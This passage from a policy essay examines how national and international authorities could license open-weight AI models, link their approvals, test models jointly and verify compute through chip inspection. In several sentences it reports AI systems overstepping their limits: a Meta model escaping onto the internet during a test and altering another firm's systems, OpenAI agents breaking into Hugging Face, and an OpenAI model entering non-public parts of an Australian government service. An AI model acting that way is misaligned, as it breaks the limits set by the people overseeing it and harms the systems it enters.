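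Once a model's weights are published, the best remaining targets for regulation are the businesses that make a large model convenient to use. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist firms Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can host open weights for customers. A government could license these hosts or forbid them to offer a particular model. It could also require download sites to verify users' identities, but Just Security warns that such checks would destroy the openness of open models and do little about misuse at home.

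*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving the weights away and selling the "stack around it", the paid services that make a model useful. These services have owners, invoices and often local offices, so a host authority can regulate them much as it regulates other imports. But that regulation won't affect an attacker who needs only the weights and so doesn't buy the services.

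### How much time a refusal can buy

Even if every dangerous capability eventually becomes public, refusing a license may delay that. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was new, predicted that licensing would "at most, buy a few years", but the delay now looks more like months.

Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in summer 2026, slightly shorter than CAISI's estimate of six to eight months and down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Two later estimates disagree with each other. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking skills and looks at GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures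 general ability as of 3 December by how much earlier the best closed models had the same score.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 4–7 |
| Barry, later in 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
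| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 (93 days) |

The evaluators used different tests, so the table doesn't prove that the gap is closing steadily. Tom's Hardware reports that chip controls and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

Models only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. The joint test of K3 included 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, took complete control of the target in 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can usually try again.

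On some tasks there may be no gap. In November the security firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and compared how well seven models found them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in every run, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm tested no Anthropic model. A delay based on the average gap would not have protected a website with those flaws.

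These lags also overstate how long most refusals would delay attackers. If an American authority stopped a company from publishing the weights of the world's best model, attackers would have to wait until an open model caught up, which might take three to eight months. But if China had refused to let Moonshot publish K3.1 Pro, attackers would have used the next-best open model. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, which is 84 days behind K3.1 Pro. The refusal would therefore have delayed attackers by at most 84 days, and by less if some other open model was better than Ergo. To maintain even this delay, China would have to refuse every later model of similar ability, and so would every other country with a developer capable of making one.

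A delay of a few months matters more when defenders can act quickly. Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in hospital software, the manufacturer releases a fix, and each month a fifth of the hospitals still without it install it. After three months 51 percent are still vulnerable, and after six months 26 percent. The delay is quite valuable here if defenders get the capable model first. It is much less valuable against biological weapons, because a new vaccine or a law on DNA screening usually takes longer than six months.

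Defenders may also need open models. Hugging Face used some to fight off the OpenAI models that attacked it in July, according to The Decoder. Stout argues more generally that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices. So an authority that refuses to let a model be published should probably arrange another way for security teams to use it, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to selected partners.

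### The exemption from American review

The US government has chosen not to review open-weight models before release, even on a voluntary basis. On 4 August White House officials told the leading companies that the new testing framework would not cover these models, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) added that an exempt model might still be reviewed later if its abilities increased sharply.

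The administration has not published its reasons. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* suggests that the administration wanted to keep the United States competitive with China. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies against a possible ban on Chinese models. He thinks they got more than they needed.

Leaving Chinese models out of the review makes practical sense because Moonshot would be unlikely to submit one to Washington. CAISI could test K3 without an agreement. But American developers can't be exempted on the same grounds. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy is right that it makes no sense to let the newer model skip the review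 because of that plan. If anything, the plan is a reason to test the model earlier and more thoroughly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models. His company sells closed models that compete with free ones, so he has a commercial interest in reviews that cover both. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

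### The case for openness and the marginal-risk test

A clinic in Nairobi that runs an open model on its own computers does not have to send patient records abroad, and the US government cannot cut off its access to the model. AI Frontiers adds that outsiders can inspect an open model for hidden faults and that local experts can adapt it to their own language or profession. If the best models are all closed, everyone else has to rent them from a few large companies. Openness also makes models cheaper, because any firm with servers can offer them. The Manhattan Institute expects this competition to push prices towards the cost of the computing.

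Because of these benefits, AI Frontiers opposes restricting open models as a precaution. It would permit them unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Özcan and colleagues would instead require the developer to show that a model is safe enough to open. AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside testing before release if necessary, which brings the two positions closer, but they still differ on what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

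Many researchers would judge a release by its marginal risk, the extra harm it causes compared with what people could do without it. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped popularise this test, and ComplexDiscovery describes a policy brief he led as the backbone of the debate. Suppose attackers using a new open model would do 50 units of harm. If they could do 47 with models they already have, publication adds only 3, and a benefit of 5 would justify it. If they could otherwise do only 10, publication adds 40, which outweighs that benefit.

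The test is fair to open models because it stops an authority from blaming a release for harm that would have happened anyway. When displacement is nearly complete, the marginal risk is close to zero. But an authority that applies the test to one release at a time can approve a large increase in risk in small steps. If each new model gives attackers 5 percent more ability than the last, each looks harmless, but after fifteen releases their ability has about doubled. The authority also needs a fixed baseline, such as the level of attacker ability that hospitals and banks can currently withstand.

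AI Frontiers' default seems right for a model that roughly matches what anyone can already download. If a model goes well beyond that, strong evidence might arrive only after publication, when the authority can no longer use it, so I think most of the burden should fall on the developer.

### A safeguard that travels with the weights

Moonshot applied a version of the marginal-risk test to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5 percent.

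A filter on a hosted service protects nobody once the weights are public, but material that Moonshot left out of K3.1 Pro's training is missing from every copy. An attacker might restore it, though this probably takes more skill and money than getting round a refusal. A licence could require developers to filter training data in this way before they publish a model's weights, and the requirement would still have some effect in countries where the authority has no power.

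The precautions had only a modest effect, however. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33 percent. Without the precautions, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and they reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of a model's hacking ability is presumably ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may also make the model less useful to a hospital that wants to check its own software.

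Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models such as Mythos, the standard is loose. Most attackers cannot use Mythos, so an open model that nearly matched it could meet the standard and still give them far more capability than they had before. A licensing authority would do better to compare a new model with the models attackers can already download.

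## Linking national authorities: recognition, notification and shared testing

Even if an authority in London made that comparison perfectly, it would have no say over what Moonshot publishes in Beijing. Governments could give the decision to a global agency. A less drastic option is to keep their own licences and link them, as the regulators of aircraft, ships, banks and genetically modified crops have done.

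### Accepting another country's approval

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's approval instead of repeating the review. Aviation depends on this. Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires each member to accept another's aircraft and crew certificates as valid if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. China has put the rule into its own law, as Trager, Harack and colleagues noted in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An Ethiopian airliner can therefore land in Guangzhou without a Chinese engineer first checking its design.

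For a new type of aircraft, the regulator in the manufacturer's country does the main review, and regulators elsewhere usually accept most of its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, accepted the design later that month. A single faulty sensor could cause the plane's software to push its nose down. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

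China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, in March 2019. European and many other authorities followed a day later, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, citing new evidence that the two crashes were alike. The European regulator, EASA, then insisted on reviewing Boeing's changes itself. It let the plane fly again in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and added some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not resume flying it until January 2023.

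The recognition system did not prevent these authorities from withdrawing an approval they had accepted, and the withdrawal worked because an aeroplane has to land where some authority can ground it. A host authority could treat a hosted AI model in much the same way, but it could not withdraw an open-weight model from use, because people can run their own copies.

Recognition would help most in countries that cannot test models themselves. A small government that admitted only models approved by a trustworthy foreign authority would be better protected than one that admitted everything. For a country with a capable authority, recognition mainly saves work, and it can increase imported risk if developers can choose which authority reviews their models.

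Suppose again that ten authorities each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous hosted model. If only the home authority reviews it and the others accept the result, every country has a 5 percent chance of admitting the model. If the developer can keep applying until one of the ten approves and the others accept that approval, the chance that all ten countries admit the model rises to about 40 percent, assuming the authorities' mistakes are independent. Aviation prevents such repeat applications by giving the main review to the regulator in the manufacturer's country, though that country also gains the most from approval.

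A second full review, like the one Europe carried out on the MAX, would cut the 5 percent to 0.25 percent if the two authorities' mistakes were unrelated. If half of each authority's mistakes came from a flaw in a test that both use, the figure would be about 2.6 percent. The second review would still be worthwhile, but a tenth would add very little.

The possibility of losing recognition also gives a home authority some reason to care about risks to other countries. If an American authority ignored a model's effects in Europe when approving it, Europe might stop accepting its approvals. This pressure comes only from countries whose recognition the developer needs, so Kenya would have much less influence than the EU.

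National authorities currently have few licences to recognise, because neither the United States nor the EU licenses AI models. China's filing process is a form of approval, but The Wire China describes the country's AI rules as heavily focused on content. A French regulator who accepted a Chinese filing might learn a lot about what a chatbot will say on politics but little about whether it can attack a hospital.

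### Certifying regulators instead of models

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, proposed a system in which an international body would check governments, not companies. It would work in five steps:

1. The leading regulators agree on minimum standards and help other countries to set up similar agencies.
2. The new body audits each jurisdiction. It checks whether the standards are in its law and whether officials can enforce them.
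3. Members refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from a jurisdiction that failed.
4. Members also refuse to export AI chips and similar inputs to it.
5. In the stronger version, a jurisdiction must put both trade restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate.

The standards could require each state to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the companies that train those models. A licensed data centre would have to turn away unlicensed developers. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's. It dates from 2023, and Trager and colleagues expected it to change.

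They based the proposal on three existing systems:

| Industry | Who audits governments | What can happen to a country that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO | Other countries can restrict or ban its airlines |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Other countries' ports can detain its ships or turn them away |
| Finance | Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering | It goes on a public grey or black list, and banks treat its business with more suspicion |

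In all three, the international body supplies the findings and national governments impose most of the penalties. The United States assesses for itself whether countries meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the FAA restored it in September 2023.

Of the options that keep national licences, certification would reduce imported risk the most, because it would change how foreign governments regulate models before anyone exports them. It would also penalise countries for exporting risk. In the earlier example, an authority approved a model because residents gained 6 units, although foreigners lost 20. If the approval brought a one in five chance of losing a certificate worth 50 units to the country, the expected loss of 10 would exceed the gain of 6.

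The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, that each member would prefer somebody else to pay for punishing a violator. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, punishment follows unless politicians act to prevent it. But this also makes the system depend on its largest members. Suppose a country earns €10 billion a year from AI exports, spread evenly across the world market, and meeting the standards would cost it €3 billion. It gains by joining a group that makes up half the market, because staying out would cost it €5 billion. If a member with half of the group's market left, staying out would cost only €2.5 billion, and the country would have a reason to leave too.

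The absence of the United States or China would do the most damage. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that powerful states have different interests in AI, whereas the existing nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. A government might also use the audits to learn about a rival's technology. The proposal tries to limit this by leaving contact with companies to national regulators and reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI.

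It also allows a smaller group to start before everyone joins. Such a group could put significant pressure on a country with a modest AI industry, but it would have trouble threatening the United States, because excluding American AI would cut off the group's own businesses from many of the best models. Refusing one dangerous model is a more credible threat than refusing all of a country's models, just as Europe could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without banning every Boeing aircraft.

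The import ban is almost useless for open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and nobody can reliably tell whether a foreign company used Qwen to write the software it sells. The training licences and chip limits could still work because they apply before a model is published, but they would have to cover every country able to produce a frontier open model. That includes China, which leads in such models and makes some of its own chips.

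### Inspecting ships and supervising banks

A host authority that can inspect what arrives does not have to trust the home authority. This approach developed in shipping because shipowners can choose which country registers a vessel, and some choose one with lax supervision. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships.

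An inspector can hold a ship in port until the owner repairs it. Inspection authorities share their results and inspect risky ships more often, and they treat a ship as riskier if its country of registration has a bad record. Owners who want fewer delays have a reason to register in a country with a better record, so the inspections also put some pressure on the authorities that register ships.

National authorities could divide up the testing of foreign AI models in the same way. If twenty of them each tested three models a year and shared the results, they would cover sixty. Each could concentrate on developers whose home authority had a poor record. The EU's AI Office already has the power to inspect foreign models, but nobody has organised a system like this.

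A ship's inspector can walk around the engine room, but the provider of a hosted model keeps the weights abroad and could show testers a safer version than the one customers use. Port inspections also only cover ships that come into port. In 2002 the *Prestige*, a tanker registered in the Bahamas, broke up off Spain while carrying fuel oil towards Asia, and it had not been due for inspection in Spain. Spanish regulators would face the same difficulty if a criminal in Brazil attacked a Spanish hospital with a model that nobody offers in Spain.

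Inspectors can examine the whole file of an open-weight model for as long as they like, which is better access than they get to most hosted models, but they cannot stop the model from crossing borders.

Banking has a different problem, because sometimes no single supervisor sees the whole business. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, one of its two main banks in the Cayman Islands and its operating headquarters in London, and it did business in around 70 countries. Luxembourg's officials were responsible for a bank that operated almost entirely elsewhere. By the time regulators closed it in July 1991, it had hidden huge losses and fraud.

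A year later the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from leading economies, issued minimum standards for international banks. Under these standards, a home supervisor should be able to oversee a bank's worldwide business and get information from its foreign offices. Both the home and the host supervisor should agree before the bank opens an office abroad. If the home supervisor can't supervise the bank adequately, the host can restrict the bank or keep it out.

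An AI developer may likewise have its headquarters in one country, train models in a second and host them in a third. Under the Basel approach, a host authority would admit the developer's models only if the home authority oversaw the developer's operations in all three countries, including its security and its unreleased models. This oversight could reduce risks that a test of the finished product would miss. For example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no foreign regulator had any obvious reason to monitor them.

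The home authority would then have to supervise exported risk properly, or its companies would lose foreign customers. As of late 2026, though, no federal law gives an American authority this kind of oversight, so a strict host would have to reject American models. Most hosts would probably make an exception, and they would have no leverage if they always did so. The approach also would not affect an open-weight developer that has no foreign office and wants no foreign customers.

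### Asking before exporting

The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms that took effect in 2003, lets the importing country decide for itself whether to accept them. Before a company first ships modified seeds for planting, the importing government must receive written notice and information about the risks. It has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and, in general, 270 days to decide. Silence does not count as consent, and the government may refuse the seeds without scientific certainty that they are harmful.

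This goes further than the duty to notify in the 2001 articles on transboundary harm, which gives the affected state no veto. For hosted models, it would address both failures of a national licence. Kenya could keep out a model that an American authority had approved, and the American company would have to consider Kenyans before launching there. But the veto would cover only use in Kenya, so Kenyan hospitals would remain exposed to attackers in countries that had consented. The deadlines are also long for AI. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about three to eight months, so a country that took all 270 days might approve a hosted model after attackers could download an equally capable open one.

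Prior consent assumes that an exporter sends something to an importer across a border. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, it does not know who will download them. A student in Nairobi may copy the file from a server in Singapore without it passing through customs. Even physical goods such as seeds have been hard to control. Farmers in southern Brazil grew genetically modified soya from smuggled Argentine seed for years before their government allowed the crop, and they could replant part of each harvest.

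A government could treat publishing a model's weights as an export to every country at once and require the consent of all of them. If 190 governments each had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, all would consent only about 15 percent of the time. This rule would come close to a worldwide ban on open weights, because the most cautious government would decide for everyone.

The Protocol has a lighter procedure for crops meant for eating or processing rather than planting. A country that approves such a crop for domestic use must post the decision and basic information about the crop on a shared website within 15 days if the crop might be exported. An AI version could require notice before release, which would give foreign hospitals some time to prepare, even for an open-weight model. The home authority would still make the decision, so notice would reduce the damage from exported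 risk more than the incentive to create it.

The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all large exporters of farm products, never joined the Cartagena Protocol. A similar treaty for AI might appeal more to countries that import models than to the two that make most of them.

### Shared testing

Governments have made more progress in testing models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network took its new name around a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator,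 according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The network has run three joint testing exercises. The second, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. This matters for exported risk because an authority that tests only in English could approve a model that gives dangerous help in Swahili. The third covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

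In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) completed its first guide to good practice, on automated tests of language models. It covers choosing a test, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping records. These details can change a test's conclusion. For example, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack described earlier. A tester who tried once would most likely have reported a failure, while one who tried ten times might have called the model dangerous.

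Canada's institute has since recommended that testers publish as much as possible while withholding details that would help attackers. France's institute has suggested identifying the decision a test will inform before running it, so that testers with little time don't produce results nobody will use. Both points matter to a licensing authority that must rely on foreign tests. If a report contains only a score, the authority can't tell whether the test covered the harm it is concerned about.

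Shared tests inform national decisions but do not replace them, so their effect on imported and exported risk depends on how each government responds. Shared testing suits open weights in one respect, because any institute can test the file without the developer's permission. But getting the result to someone who can still delay publication is difficult, and it did not happen with K3.

For closed models, testing before release depends on both the developer and its home government. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute early access to new models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Anthropic had stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Business Times'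 *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* attributes the story to the Telegraph and says that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented.

If the report is right, a request was enough to cut off one of the world's most capable foreign testers. Britain got its access back because it had a minister who could lobby Washington, which Kenya's institute would presumably have found harder. A reliable arrangement would need a written right of access. The American position in the network makes such a right look less likely. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the US testing centre CAISI, wrote in February that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

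### The American-Chinese warning channel

Tests will miss some dangers, so governments also need a way to warn each other when something goes wrong. To do that, they must first hear about incidents in their own countries, and few are set up to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent, at most seven, had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

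The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in New York on 20 September 2026 that Washington had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes the Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao, who thought it could become the first American-Chinese mechanism specifically for AI crises. He saw it as an advantage that the two governments would not have to trust each other first.

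Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements. Their main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) thought such working-level steps were worthwhile, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

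The strongest argument for the channel is that an accident can look like an attack. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, according to Lim and Kok. If a similar swarm got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government had sent it. A prompt call could prevent retaliation and help the company shut the agents out.

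That call could fail in several ways. Shortly before the November talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents either side had to report or what should happen after an alert. Older lines between the two countries have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI companies will usually know about an incident first, and Lim and Kok call the companies' involvement a missing element. The White House's AI task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents, which would help the American side if companies comply.

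The notification threshold needs care because officials will learn to ignore alerts if it is too low, and the first alert may arrive after the damage if it is too high. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments can design triggers to pick out the incidents that need several countries to contain them. An agent copying itself between countries should qualify, but a leaked password at one company probably would not.

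Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The next day Trump told journalists that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

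Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Before the summit, Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would matter more for licensing than the military promise, but no public account seems to show what resulted.

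The channel is therefore an agreement to talk, with most of the details still unspecified. Even a good version would cover only the United States and China. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. Under a strictly bilateral arrangement, the United States would have to warn China about an accident like that only if it threatened China, and would not have to warn Australia at all.

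A warning also does not change the decision to release a model. It can reduce the harm from imported risk once trouble starts, and the embarrassment of having to issue one may make a government slightly more careful about exported risk. A warning can lead the provider of a hosted model to switch it off, but with an open-weight model it can only help defenders prepare.

### A common standard for open-weight models

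Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China in June 2026 that the two countries begin with open-weight models. They recommended a technical working group, which could start without a treaty, to share concerns and good practice. The group might later agree on standards for high-risk open models.

Loke and Casper mainly argue that limits on open models are easier to verify than limits on closed ones. If the United States promised that no American company would train a closed model with certain hacking skills, China would have to trust that promise or demand access to American data centres. If both countries promised not to let companies publish a model with those skills, each could download the other's releases and test them. Loke and Casper add that both governments value open models and would face a public backlash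 if one caused a disaster.

This advantage would extend well beyond the two countries. If Moonshot does not publish a model, it is unavailable in Kenya too, so Kenya would be protected without having to negotiate. Few other ways of linking authorities would reduce both the risk a country imports through open weights and the risk it exports.

But this verification comes only after the weights are published. Chinese testers who downloaded an American model and found that it broke the standard would have excellent evidence but could not recall the copies. The standard would therefore need to require a hosted trial before publication, longer than the one Moonshot gave K3 and open to the other country's testers. A company could host a weaker model during the trial, but the testers could expose the switch later by comparing the published model's answers with those they had recorded.

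The two sides would also have to agree on how to test. American and Chinese evaluators could test the same model and reach different conclusions because one group tried harder to bring out the model's abilities. The international network's guide is meant to solve such problems, but China does not belong to the network. The two governments could adopt the guide's methods without settling whether China should join.

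American and Chinese interests are less aligned than the proposal suggests. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, while the strongest American ones are closed, so a common limit on open weights would restrict China more. Loke and Casper recognise that China values open models partly because they soften the effect of American chip controls, and that either side might use safety standards against the other. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* cites a warning from a Chinese state-affiliated account that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. The new American limits on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, which probably made agreement harder.

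In the column, Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg recommends aiming for mutual visibility instead of a grand bargain. Even that would require changes in China, where only five of ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to figures she cites from the research group Concordia AI. Requiring developers to publish these results alongside the weights would be much less burdensome than a ban, and each country could check the results by repeating the tests.

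China is better placed than the United States to enforce a stricter standard. Chinese officials could add a test for dangerous skills to the criteria in their draft export rules. American export controls do not cover published model weights, so the US government could agree on a limit with China and then have no clear legal way to stop Meta from exceeding it.

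## An international body for AI oversight

A treaty could oblige the US government to pass the missing law, and an international body could check whether it had done so. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (Klein and Patrick, 2024). They wanted it to inspect the most powerful systems, test them against safety standards and restrict how companies deployed them.

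Proposals like this combine several powers. Governments would find some much easier to give up than others, and the powers differ in how they would address imported and exported risk.

### Four powers

An international body could assess the science, set standards, inspect for compliance, or grant and refuse licences. In the earlier example, an authority approved a model because its own residents gained 6 units, although people abroad lost 20.

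A scientific panel could estimate the harm abroad, which is 20 in this example. Publishing the estimate would make it harder for the authority to ignore. A standard-setting body could require authorities to count harm abroad, and inspectors could tell other governments whether this authority had done so. A licensing body that answered to everyone would refuse the model, because the world as a whole would lose 14.

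| Power | Imported risk | Exported risk | Sovereignty given up | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Helps weak authorities judge foreign models | Makes harm abroad harder to ignore | Almost none | The UN's climate panel |
| Setting standards | Falls if foreign authorities follow them | Falls if they count harm abroad | Little if advisory, more if binding | ICAO, for aviation |
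| Inspecting compliance | Shows which foreign approvals to trust | Exposes governments that break the rules | Foreign officials enter sensitive sites | The IAEA, for nuclear material |
| Granting or refusing licences | Falls directly, for the models covered | The home country no longer decides alone | The final say over a country's own industry | The International Seabed Authority |

International licensing is rare. The International Seabed Authority grants contracts to explore for minerals under the high seas, and governments gave up fairly little by granting it that power because none of them owned the seabed. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for mining there under American law. A mining company applied within days. The European Commission approves many medicines for the whole EU at once, but EU countries share a court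 and a parliament.

Governments considered an international licensing body for nuclear energy in 1946. The American Baruch Plan would have had this body own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and license the rest. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) considered an international monopoly, a non-proliferation regime and a verification regime for AI, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

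### What the atomic agency does

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, leaves reactor licensing to national regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to have a licensing system. The agency publishes safety standards, which are mostly advisory, and sends experts to review a country's arrangements if the government invites them.

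Its compulsory inspections instead check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, called safeguards. Each government declares its material and facilities. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, fit seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the records. They try to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, in time for other governments to react.

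The agency cannot punish anyone. If its board finds that a government has broken its agreement, the board reports the breach to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

The treaty also recognises those five as nuclear powers and does not require them to accept safeguards, though they have volunteered some civilian sites. An exact copy of this system for AI would inspect Kenya's data centres thoroughly but let the United States and China choose which of theirs to open to inspectors, so it would miss nearly all the frontier models.

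The agency has also had trouble detecting activities that governments did not declare. Until 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly checked declared material. Afterwards the agency developed an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice, but only in countries that accept it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a system fairly close to the actual division of labour. National regulators would assess risks and approve models, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their work. A second agreement would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. Because licensing would remain national, the home regulator would still have an incentive to shift risk to other countries, but its country could lose access to chips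 if it did so too openly.

### What inspectors could count

Nuclear safeguards depend on nuclear material being scarce and hard to make. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Only a few companies design the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them outside China, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments could therefore register new chips as they leave the factory and later check that the chips are where their owners say.

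Chips already in use are a bigger problem, especially smuggled ones. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days for 100,000 chips or about ten months for 10,000. Smugglers are thought to have brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, which could finish the run in under five days if they were all in one place.

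Data centres are easier to find than chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws roughly 14 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. Satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are doing.

To check the training itself, inspectors need records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the run, and inspectors could repeat parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could check a random sample of chips. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of picking at least one of the 10,000.

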